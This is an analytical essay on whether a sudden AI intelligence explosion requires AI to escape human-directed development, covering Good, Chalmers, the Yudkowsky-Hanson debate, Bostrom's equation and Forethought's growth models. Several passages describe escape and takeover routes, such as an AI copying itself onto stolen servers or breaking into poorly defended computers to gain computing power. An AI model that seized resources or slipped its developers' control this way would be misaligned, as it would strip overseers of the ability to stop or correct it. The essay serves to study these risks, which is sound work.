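# The sudden AI breakout scenario: does it require escape from human-directed development?

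## What the breakout scenario claims and what humans now supply

The breakout scenario is a forecast that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, AI might pass quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, mainly through its own work on AI. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, set out the basic argument in the early 1960s. For decades it interested mainly futurists, science fiction writers and a few philosophers, but it has become a practical matter because the companies that build the most capable models now use them to help build the next ones. Descriptions of the scenario often combine two events, AI improving very fast and AI escaping human control, and it is not obvious that they must occur together. AI might have to stop depending on people before it could improve itself very fast, or the dependence might end afterwards as a result of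 the speed, or it might not end at all.

Writers define the key terms differently, and some of the differences affect the answer. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far above it. Here, "fast" means anything from days to about a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word more narrowly. According to Thorstad (2024), *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days, and "moderate" if it took months or years.

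Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build better AI still. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, applies the term even when people do almost all of the work. The *Technical primer* (November 2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes a narrower usage, in which the term means full automation with no human intervention. The wide definition is safer, because the narrow one settles part of the question in advance by excluding any loop that involves people.

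An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round makes the next one larger or brings it sooner, so that progress speeds up. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses a broader definition, which would also include a case where AI takes over the research and the pace of progress jumps, then holds steady at the new level. Neither definition implies that AI has escaped anyone's control.

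### Good's argument

Good's argument takes up only a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965. An ultraintelligent machine, by Good's definition, is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Laid out as premises, with the one that Good left unstated put in its place, the argument runs:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
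2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities in which this machine far surpasses people.
3. So the machine could design a machine better than itself.
4. (Unstated.) Each new machine can take the same step again, with gains that do not fade.
5. So there is an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reasons that a machine better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than the best that people can design. Because people designed the first machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same.

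That gives a sequence of ever more intelligent machines, but a sequence can rise for ever without getting far. Suppose the first machine improves on itself by 10 per cent, its successor manages 5 per cent, the next 2.5, and so on. Each machine is more capable than its maker, but none gets more than about 21 per cent above the start. With a steady 10 per cent, the forty-ninth successor would be over a hundred times as capable as the first machine. (This assumes that intelligence has a scale on which such sums make sense, which Chalmers accepts for simplicity and others dispute.) The argument therefore depends mostly on its unstated premise. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies repetition as implicit in Good's text, and Thorstad adds that the growth has to be sustained over many orders of magnitude, which is a much stronger claim than that it is rapid now. World population,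 for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and one well-known model of 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

Chalmers supports the premise with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example is Turing, whose design ability was only a little above average but who helped to design the computer, while the average person designs hardly anything important. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper objects that such an example shows the thesis holding at one point, while the argument requires it to hold at all higher levels of intelligence. That seems right, though it leaves the premise unsupported rather than refuted. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*,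 Good (1962) considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and called it "odds on" that it does not. He gave no argument for this, and in the same essay he guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

Even steady gains fall short of an explosion if every round takes as long as the last. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months. At that pace, forty-nine rounds take more than twelve years. The length of each round, or generation time, therefore matters as much as the size of each gain. Chalmers gives the extreme case, in which each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker and also works twice as fast. If the first round takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many rounds fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits would intervene before that.

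Good wrote little about control. He said the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention anyone need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Docility affects whether the invention turns out well, but the explosion would follow with or without it. Good also considered a selfish machine that refuses to design its own replacement. In 1962 he answered that people could get round this by "permitting the machine to improve itself", for example by becoming larger. In the 1965 version, the machine improves itself "by acquiring new equipment", but Good no longer mentions permission and doesn't say who supplies the equipment. His argument therefore removes people from the design work but leaves open who pays and who decides.

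Chalmers is more explicit, saying that the conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. These include disasters and active prevention, such as people halting the research because they conclude that an explosion would be bad. So the explosion can happen only if people don't stop it, though they may still be able to.

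### How a frontier model comes about

We can see what human work an AI would have to do without by following a frontier model, one of today's most capable models, from idea to release. There is no standard description of this process. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) divide it by job, into the tasks of research scientists and those of research engineers. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide it by stage. Neither division covers everything that a company does, but together they cover much of it.

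The process begins with a hunch that a different training method would work better, or a question about why a model behaves oddly. Testing each idea takes computing time, so part of a research scientist's job is deciding which ones to test. AI has begun to help with these decisions too. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), in some cases more accurately than human experts. In some projects, AI systems now propose and test ideas themselves. According to AISI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

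The idea is then tested in an experiment, usually a small one. Someone has to write and debug the code, assemble the data, spread the job across many machines, watch for crashes and interpret the results. AI has taken over more of this stage than any other. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic put the share of its merged code written by its model Claude at 80 per cent in May 2026. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) cites an OpenAI employee who described AI systems running experiments under human direction.

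Methods that survive go into pretraining, the long and expensive run in which a neural network learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection. People choose the data and the model's size, allocate the chips, and oversee the run. Chan and colleagues describe monitoring large runs as tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and improvised interventions, and they found little data on how well AI can do it.

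Next comes reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The human role here has changed a good deal. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, one company employee reported using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments, far more than one person could have built. Language models also do much of the grading, at a scale no human staff could match. People still decide what the model should become good at and what counts as a good answer. These decisions take less work than writing the tasks by hand, but they determine what the training produces.

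Testing follows training, though the two overlap. Researchers measure what the model can do, including how people could misuse it, and check whether it behaves as intended. AI can run these tests and summarise the results, but people choose the tests and decide what result is good enough. Managers use those judgments to decide whether to release the model, restrict it, or send it back for more work.

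For self-improvement, the human decision to let a new model work on its successor matters more than the decision to release it. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often start using new models in their own work before the public gets them. Self-improvement can therefore happen inside the company, and a rule about public release would not affect it.

Every step also depends on work that isn't research. People raise the money, hire the staff, buy or rent the chips and keep them running. The chips come from an industry that needs years to build a new factory.

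### Three ways of not needing people

The human contributions in this account are of different sorts, and an AI could become independent of each separately.

One thing humans now supply is labour. AI has labour independence when AI research would go on at full speed without human researchers. The full-speed requirement is demanding, because even if AI does nine tenths of the work, the project stalls without people if the remaining tenth still needs them. Labour independence also requires more than what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point at which a system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

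A system has resource independence when it obtains chips, power, money and data without people granting them. Making these resources is not enough. Even if robots one day build and run a chip factory, an AI that uses the chips will depend on the factory's owner as long as the owner decides who gets them.

People also direct AI development by choosing the goals and tests and deciding which systems to train, keep, copy and release. This direction takes few people and few hours, so it is easy to overlook when counting who does the work. An AI would be independent of human direction if it had taken over these choices or if people had stopped making them.

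In a hypothetical laboratory, AI does all the research. Thousands of copies of a model think up ideas, write the code, run the experiments and train the successor. The last human researcher left a year ago, and the work has not slowed down. A few managers still choose what the next model should be good at, read the test results, and decide whether it replaces the current one. They also pay for the electricity and can stop the run. The laboratory has complete labour independence but no resource independence, and people still direct it. Good's premises don't rule out an explosion there. Davidson and colleagues use the full automation of research and engineering at leading laboratories as their central example of a loop in AI software. If it led to an explosion, they would expect power to concentrate among the people who own the chips and the algorithms.

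A real laboratory might be less tidy than this example. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Managers who can stop a run but can no longer follow what happens in it still have control, but it is much less informed. They might approve whatever the system recommends. Still, this weakening of human direction would be a result of the explosion and would come after it had begun.

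A system can also escape without improving itself. Computer worms do no research, yet for decades they have spread to machines whose owners never agreed to host them, which is a crude form of resource independence. An AI system that copied itself onto stolen servers would have escaped in the ordinary sense of the word, even if it wasn't getting any smarter.

A second family of arguments starts from cases like that one and attributes the danger to natural selection. Where AI systems vary and some get copied more than others, traits that help a system persist and multiply will spread, whether or not anyone wanted them. On this view, speed is secondary, and AI could escape human control over many years without an intelligence explosion.

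## The view that one system could break away by improving itself

In the best-known account of a breakout, a single AI learns to improve itself and pulls far ahead of everything else, so selection among many systems plays little part. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, defended this account against the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. He predicted a "fast, local increase in capability". "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, though he allowed that a two-year takeoff would serve his argument as well. "Local" meant inside one AI system rather than across the whole economy. The debate continued with a live rematch in June 2011 and a further post by Hanson in 2014, both listed in Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

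### Returns on reinvestment

The argument depends on what Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI uses mental effort to get better algorithms or more hardware, and the return is the additional mental effort it can then put into the next round of improvements. People have long done something similar, since farming fed more inventors and writing let discoveries accumulate, but they have never been able to use these gains to build better brains.

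Self-improvement of this kind is easy to start but hard to sustain. A compiler, which translates a program into a form that a machine can run efficiently, can make itself faster by compiling its own code, but doing so again gains nothing. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb and even its rules for revising them, but it ran out of improvements after a few rounds. In the debate, Yudkowsky compared such programs to a man who buys one bond and spends the interest. He gains the same amount every year, and his income would compound only if he kept using the interest to buy more bonds.

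One can test the strength of a feedback loop by changing its output and seeing what happens to the research. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had received sealed computers from 2018, the time chips took to double in power would have dropped from eighteen months to about seventeen, because the engineers' own thinking limited progress. Hanson replied that a chip expert in the discussion seemed to disagree. If the engineers had been software running on Intel's chips, then chips from six doublings ahead would have made them work sixty-four times as fast.

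Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to show how a small difference in returns can decide the outcome. Enrico Fermi's team built it from uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If k is below 1, a reaction dies away. As the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod, the neutron count rose and levelled off several times. Then k reached 1.0006 and the count kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down twenty-eight minutes later. The count rose this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the reaction could not grow without them. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had produced the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

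In an AI that improves itself, k corresponds to the return on each round of improvement, and the late neutrons correspond to whatever makes a round slow. The generation time is long if the loop has to wait for new chip factories, and short if it needs only new software or computers that can be rented the same day. If k is below 1, extra intelligence soon stops producing enough improvement to sustain the process, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one. If k is a little above 1, AI behaves like the world economy, growing steadily and perhaps much faster than now, with no single system far in front. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this second view to Hanson, but he himself expected a k well above 1 and short rounds. He offered the reactor only as a simple process with a threshold, and it is not evidence for his expectation.

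Yudkowsky argued against the middle case, in which a self-improving system takes off gently. When a system's gains help it make further gains, small departures from steady growth compound, so the process should "either flatline or blow up". Growth would stay gentle only if returns diminished at just the right rate all the way up. It would therefore count against him "to some degree", he wrote, if programmers pushed an AI up to ordinary human ability while it was still unable to redesign itself. Something like this has since happened, as companies have raised general-purpose models to around that level over several years, through research and training runs that people planned. His analysis ruled out a stronger case, in which the makers push a system smoothly past the smartest humans and it still neither understands its own workings nor improves itself explosively. Today's models are so uneven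 in their abilities that it is hard to say how close they are to that case.

### Bostrom's equation and the crossover

Bostrom put the same idea into a more general form in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the optimisation power that goes into improving it, divided by its recalcitrance, which is Bostrom's word for resistance to improvement:

dI/dt = O/R

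Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that people and the system itself put into improving it, and R is how hard improvement is. Bostrom gives no unit for intelligence, so we can't use the equation to make a forecast. But it does separate the amount of effort from how much each bit of effort achieves, which are easy to confuse.

A toy version makes the crossover easier to understand. Suppose that people contribute a constant effort c, and that the system contributes effort equal to its own intelligence:

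dI/dt = (c + I)/R

At the start, I is close to zero and people do nearly all the work. The crossover comes when I = c. If all the people stopped working then, progress would continue at half the speed. When I = 9c, the system does nine tenths of the work, and progress would slow by only a tenth if the people stopped.

With R constant, total effort (c + I) grows exponentially, at the same percentage rate before and after the crossover. If the first doubling takes two years, so does every later one. If people leave at the crossover, they delay everything that follows by at most one doubling, or two years. If they leave when I = 9c, the delay is less than four months.

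The outcome depends on how R changes as the system gets more intelligent. If improvement gets easier, so that R halves whenever c + I doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's extreme case, and intelligence in the model becomes infinite after four years. If improvement instead gets harder at the same rate, with R doubling whenever c + I doubles, intelligence grows by the same amount each year.

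| Total effort compared with the start | Improvement gets harder | R stays constant | Improvement gets easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (the crossover) | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 10 times | 18 years | 6.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 1,998 years | 20 years | just under 4 years |

The crossover comes after two years in every column, so learning that a system has passed it would not tell us whether an explosion was coming. After the crossover, people matter less and less to the pace of progress. Any explosion would have begun earlier, because when R is constant or falling, progress speeds up from the first day, while people still do most of the work. If people left at the crossover and R still depended on I in the same way, the runaway in the last column would still happen, about nine months later.

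The model favors the breakout view in one respect, because it adds c and I together as if people and AI were interchangeable. This leaves out the case where the last tenth of the work still needs a person.

Bostrom had several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Programmers might miss one key insight for years, and when they found it, Bostrom wrote, "the AI might leapfrog from below to radically above human level". There might also be an overhang, a stock of existing computers or written knowledge that a new AI could use immediately. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to this part of the book, summarises the expectation that success at human level would attract investment, and that after the crossover the system's own growing contribution would become the main source of effort.

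A comment on *Superintelligence 6* calls this case weak. Overhangs are one-off events, and developers have probably used them up already, so the case depends mostly on a huge increase in effort. In the toy model, a one-off windfall moves a system further down its column but not into another column. Yudkowsky thought a windfall could do more, because extra hardware might raise the value of every later software improvement. He compared this to adding identical bricks to a uranium pile, which can take it past the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction because each neutron then has more uranium to hit. That is possible for AI, but nobody has measured where such a threshold would lie, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he saw very little way to quantify it.

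### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky relied mainly on human ancestry to support the claim that returns are high. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet humans have been to the Moon. Natural selection produced the difference in about five million years, and each step didn't take ten times as long as the one before. If better brains had become steeply harder to build, one would expect other species to have nearly caught up with the leader. One would also expect brains to have shrunk as they became more efficient, but they grew. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if more thinking had brought little benefit, a more efficient brain would have done the same work using less energy.

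Natural selection is also a very poor designer. It cannot plan ahead, and it never used the intelligence of one species to design the next. By Yudkowsky's calculation, it takes 875 generations to spread a mutation that improves fitness by 3 per cent through half a million individuals. If natural selection reached human intelligence without getting stuck, engineers with foresight should do at least as well, and an AI that can use each improvement to help find the next should do better still. Yudkowsky also inferred that a few final changes to a design might make a moderately capable mind enormously capable. He called the evidence for this "only a light suggestion", since five million years leaves room for many changes.

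One objection is that the Moon landing took language, writing and a large population as well as a better brain, because these let people build on what others had found out. If humans gained most of their power by crossing that one threshold, an AI cannot cross it again, and larger or better brains might add much less. Yudkowsky accepted that humans had crossed thresholds of this kind but suspected that others remained. For example, people can't copy a skill directly from one head to another or make a thousand copies of their best scientist.

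Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, gave a different answer in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that a chimpanzee's success depends mostly on things other than technological ability, so evolution had not been steadily selecting for it. Changes that would have made chimpanzees' ancestors far better at technology could have been easy and still have gone unused for millions of years. Once such abilities began to aid survival and reproduction, they improved quickly. Humans are also better than chimpanzees at the tasks for which evolution did select chimpanzees, but by a much smaller margin. AI developers, by contrast, constantly pursue useful abilities and would adopt an easy improvement as soon as they found it. Christiano therefore expected AI systems that were fairly good at research to arrive before brilliant ones, and to speed up change in the world noticeably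 in the meantime.

This seems a good reply to the idea of a sudden jump. It is a weaker objection to the claim that better minds don't become steeply harder to build, although it makes that claim harder to test. If selection for intelligence grew stronger among our ancestors, the later gains took more selection than we would infer from their dates. Yudkowsky had considered this and concluded that the record was still compatible with returns in proportion to effort. Such returns correspond to a constant R in the toy model, which gives compound growth but no runaway in four years. So evolution provides some evidence against a fizzle but little evidence for a takeoff lasting weeks.

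### Hanson's objections

Hanson accepted that AI could speed up growth a great deal. He expected the next great change in the economy to be on the scale of farming or industry, perhaps with output doubling every month. But he rejected the idea that one small project might outgrow everyone else. He estimated that an unimportant program would have to grow in capability by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, before it could take over the world. He said that doing this in a week was far outside the experience of anyone who studied growth. Yudkowsky replied that the figure was too high. He pictured some years of ordinary development up to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude, and further growth once the AI had advanced nanotechnology.

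One of Hanson's reasons came from his earlier essay *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), which argued that futurists habitually imagine parts of the economy that hardly depend on the rest, such as self-sufficient space colonies. People became rich through a worldwide division of labour, and innovation in one place relies on innovation elsewhere. An AI project gets its chips, power and most of its ideas from outside. For it to pull ahead alone, the work it does itself would have to matter more than everything it gets from others.

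Hanson also thought that ability consists mostly of an accumulation of particular facts, skills and methods. He expected minds to be like cities, which work well because countless details are right. No theorist will discover a deep principle of urban design and use it to build a city worth many times as much as New York. Hanson took seriously Lenat's lesson from EURISKO that AI systems learned slowly because they contained so little knowledge. Lenat went on to found Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

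Yudkowsky answered that stored sentences were not knowledge. A chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc, he argued, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, so what matters is the machinery that makes learning possible. The later history of AI partly supports both him and Hanson. Language models did not get their abilities from hand-written facts, and a general learning method turned out to be essential. But the method needed an immense amount of human writing to learn from, and much of the progress since has come from more data, more computing power and many separate refinements, which is closer to Hanson's city than to one deep insight.

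The other main dispute was over whether improvements would spread between rivals. People leak, sell and copy useful ideas, so the leading country or firm seldom pulls away for good. Yudkowsky thought AI would be an exception because different AI systems had so little in common. He expected that an improvement to one program's internal code would be useless to a rival with another design, so only the original program would benefit, and its gains would compound. If returns were high enough, even a seven-day lead could become decisive. By 2013, Yudkowsky had moved some way towards Hanson's view, partly because open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing algorithms. Sharing has since become easier still, because most leading language models are variants of one design, the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Companies keep many of their methods secret, but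 a rival that learns a secret can often use it.

*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds a condition that both men's arguments imply. For one project to pull away, self-improvement must be its fastest way to progress. A system that doubles its own abilities every month gains no lasting lead if the rest of the field combined improves just as quickly and shares its results.

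Even a shared takeoff might leave people behind. Yudkowsky compared humans in an economy of self-improving AIs to a country that can't receive investment or adopt new technology. AI systems could trade improvements with each other, but nobody could install those improvements in a human brain. Hanson's picture is therefore a reply to the fear that one system will dominate, but it doesn't show that people would keep control of many systems.

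Hanson's broadest objection was to the growth mathematics. An equation that includes only two things that speed each other up will easily run to infinity. In real economies dozens of factors interact, some of them slowing others, and the total usually grows at a steady rate with rare jumps. Hanson also wasn't persuaded that an AI could easily surpass the human mind just because the mind has obvious flaws. He wrote that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Yudkowsky guessed that removing human distractions and dead ends could bring a gain of three orders of magnitude or more, but this was an estimate of how much room there is for improvement, and Hanson had asked how quickly anyone could find the improvements.

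### What must come before the breakout

Yudkowsky's version comes close to requiring labour independence. He thought that until an AI could do computer science about as well as people can, it might be unable to improve itself, and its programmers would have to keep improving it. He expected the steepest growth once it could do AI theory for itself. This is a lower threshold than Good's ultraintelligent machine, since a system could be excellent at designing AI and still be bad at manipulating people, for example. Bostrom's equation sets no such threshold. People can contribute throughout an explosion, and their share of the work shrinks because the system's share grows, so labour independence could arrive late, as one of the explosion's results.

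Neither of them needs an AI that starts out with resources of its own. Yudkowsky suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power for its AI to match all the human thought that goes into the relevant problems. His argument requires existing hardware to support a lot of improvement, because waiting for new factories would slow each round, but it matters much less who pays for that hardware. He also imagined an AI that was improving too slowly and broke into poorly defended computers across the internet to speed itself up. Seizing resources would then help to set off the explosion. But he noted that renting a bigger cluster might work as well, and an owner could agree to that.

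By the end of Yudkowsky's story, the AI no longer depends on anyone else for resources. It works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made ones from laboratories, uses them to build molecular machines, and then makes its own processors. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved predicting the structure of natural proteins, but molecular factories have not followed. Designing working machines out of new proteins is a much larger task, and Yudkowsky had in mind a system far more general than AlphaFold. Still, the step from solving a scientific problem to controlling one's own supply of hardware looks longer now than it did in 2013.

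The argument has an acknowledged gap on human direction. To study growth by itself, Yudkowsky assumed that nobody was deliberately impeding the AI. Bostrom expected optimisation power to increase "at least in the absence of deliberate measures to prevent this from happening". This qualification, like Chalmers's "absent defeaters", leaves people able to stop the process at the start, but not once the system has become too capable for anyone to overrule. Yudkowsky's preferred outcome kept a form of human choice, in which the builders would specify the AI's goals so carefully that it preserved them through every rewrite. He expected such care to slow a project down and put it at a disadvantage against less careful rivals.

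How long people would have to act depends on how fast the takeoff is and how much of it they could see. Hanson pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". In that version, the AI could undergo an intelligence explosion without escaping from its developers, who guard it, pay for its computers and let it run.

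## The view that progress could explode inside a laboratory that humans still direct

Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and several colleagues, mostly in papers for Forethought, have described how an explosion could happen inside a company where AI takes over the research while people keep control of the goals, the budget and the chips. They borrow their equations from economists who study innovation, so it is possible to check how each human contribution affects the pace. They consider Bostrom's takeoff of minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because a company has only so many chips and needs months to train a leading model. Even under very aggressive assumptions, they find that takeoff lasts months.

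### Three loops

AI could speed up its own development in three ways. One is the software loop, in which AI improves the algorithms, the training data and the techniques that developers apply after training. The company then uses these improvements to build a better AI, without needing new hardware.

In the chip technology loop, AI develops better chips by taking over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits. AI running on the better chips then does better chip research. A new design can go into production within weeks, but printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year at recent rates.

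In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials, build the factories and run them. More factories make more chips, which train more and better AI, which designs better robots.

Davidson and colleagues roughly estimated the delay in each loop, the chance that the loop would accelerate without the others, and how far it could go before reaching physical limits. They measured the last of these in effective compute, the computing power that today's methods would need to get the same result.

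| Loop | Work that AI takes over | What people still supply | Main delay | Chance of accelerating | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | Chips, power, money, direction | Months to train a model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Factories and their staff, money, direction | Months to refit factories and print chips | 65% | A millionfold |
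| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories | Land, permits, ownership, direction | Years to build a factory | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold |

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because robots that can build robots face weaker diminishing returns than researchers do. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and better designs increase output further. If the software loop were too weak to accelerate alone, the loops might still accelerate together. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology combined and about 90 per cent for all three loops. These estimates exclude regulation, war and anything else people might do to hold the process back.

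They expect AI to take over software research first, because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip researchers work at other companies and pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship, and robots have improved relatively slowly. In one scenario they find plausible, a quick software explosion stalls after about a thousandfold gain, and a slower explosion, which has to wait for factories, follows much later.

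As the loops widen, AI needs fewer human workers, but more owners have to cooperate. One company with enough chips could run the software loop, which is the fastest, in its own data centres, so fewer people are in a position to stop it than the wider loops. To extend the loop to chip technology, the company would need the cooperation of firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The full production loop would also involve mining, construction and energy companies in many more countries.

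### The growth equation

To work out whether the software loop would accelerate, researchers start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises the level of technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is the efficiency of software. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers, or do something equally useful. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by only about half. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once software is four times as efficient, the same team achieves half the percentage gain per year.

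With human researchers, L grows only as fast as a company can hire. Once AI does all the research, the size of the workforce depends on the amount of computing power, C, and on how efficiently the software uses it:

L = C · A

Substituting this into the first equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the company gets no more chips, C stays fixed, and dividing both sides by A shows that A's percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Better software speeds up research by supplying more workers, but it also slows research down because the easy ideas have gone. If the first effect is stronger, so that λ is larger than β, growth gets faster as software gets better. Forethought's researchers usually write the comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, and growth accelerates when r is above 1. In the equation, A then passes every finite level before a certain date, which mathematicians call a singularity.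 Nobody in the field seems to think that anything real would become infinite, but the equation might describe events well for a long stretch before it broke down.

The ratio also has a meaning that researchers can look for in data. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when all the research effort so far doubles. Imagine a laboratory that has put in 100 researcher-years and then puts in another 100. The next doubling of effort will take 200 researcher-years, twice as much. If r is 1.2, the AI workforce has meanwhile grown about 2.3 times, so it gets through the extra work in less time than before. If r is 0.8, the workforce has grown only about 1.7 times and takes longer. (For simplicity, this example ignores duplicated work.)

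If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ), or about 0.93, times as long as the one before. These savings compound. If the first doubling takes a month, software is a thousand times as efficient after about seven and a half months and a million times after about eleven. The infinite series of doublings would take about fifteen months.

If λ is lowered to 0.4, r falls to 0.8. Each doubling then takes about 7 per cent longer than the last, so progress continues without a singularity. If the first doubling again takes a month, software is a thousand times as efficient after fourteen months and a million times after three and a half years. Long-run outcomes differ greatly depending on whether r is above or below 1, but the difference is small for the first thousandfold gain, which takes fourteen months here rather than seven and a half.

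*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the philosopher Toby Ord wrote in August 2026, uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. In the first case above, Ord's r is 1.1 and Forethought's usual r is 1.2. The two are easy to confuse because both cross 1 at the same point.

Ord also points out that an equation in which A stands for efficiency describes an explosion of labour. The equation could understate what would happen, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent as well as more efficient. But it could also overstate the change. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and in fields without such checks a system might stay mediocre however much computing power it had. A vast increase in A would then mean a vast number of workers with the same weaknesses.

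### What the estimates come to

Nobody can yet observe r in a laboratory without human researchers, so the estimates start from the record of human research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) began with computer vision, the field with the best data. The research institute Epoch AI had estimated that each time the number of researchers in the field doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times.

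They then adjusted this figure five times. They doubled it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raised it to 4 to include improvements that developers make after training. They lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer be growing, and to 1.7 because past researchers could pick up easy gains at each new scale of hardware. They lowered it again to 1.2 because returns should get worse as software approaches its limits. Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first.

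The result is sensitive to each of these judgments. The first adjustment, for example, is a compromise between two kinds of indirect evidence. Small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. If we use the lower number and leave every other step alone, r is almost exactly 1, which is the borderline for acceleration. With the higher number, r is about 1.5, which implies clear acceleration.

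Later work has not narrowed the range much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows published estimates of r on both sides of 1 and describes two errors that bias them in opposite directions. Some estimates assume that software improves threefold a year, whereas the article's best guess is about tenfold, and plausibly anywhere from twofold to fiftyfold. Since r counts doublings, replacing three with ten would roughly double those estimates. But much of the measured progress may have come from a few methods that work better with more computing power, which would make the estimates too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because it could not repeat those gains. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the data are too weak and the models too poorly specified to settle the matter, and that researchers would learn more from targeted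 experiments. That seems right, because more historical data won't help much when the uncertainty is about how to interpret it.

Davidson and Houlden turned r into a forecast by simulating a company that can replace each researcher with thirty equally able AI copies, each thinking thirty times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900. They expected this to make software progress only about eight times as fast, with a range from two to thirty-two, because many workers in parallel duplicate effort and all of them need computing power for experiments. They also put a ceiling on software, between six and sixteen orders of magnitude above the starting point, and made r fall steadily to zero as software improved towards it. They set the ceiling by estimating how far AI training falls short of human learning, and then how far human learning falls short of the best possible, though they describe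 the second estimate as largely guesswork.

Their simulations gave about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would fit at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into one year. About three years separated GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, from ChatGPT. The chance of fitting in at least ten years was about 20 per cent. They thought that fitting thirty years of progress into one would require a major new approach to AI or implausibly large gains in efficiency.

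With the middle value for every input, including r = 1.2, progress doesn't keep speeding up, as it would in an explosion in the strict sense. The first doubling of software takes about eleven days, and each of the next few is slightly shorter. But r falls as software improves, and it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. The pace therefore peaks less than a fifth above where it started and then declines. The first year still brings a little over three years' worth of progress, but that comes from the eightfold jump at the start, when AI takes over the labour. The feedback contributes very little in this case, though it matters much more in the extreme outcomes, where r starts high and the ceiling is far away.

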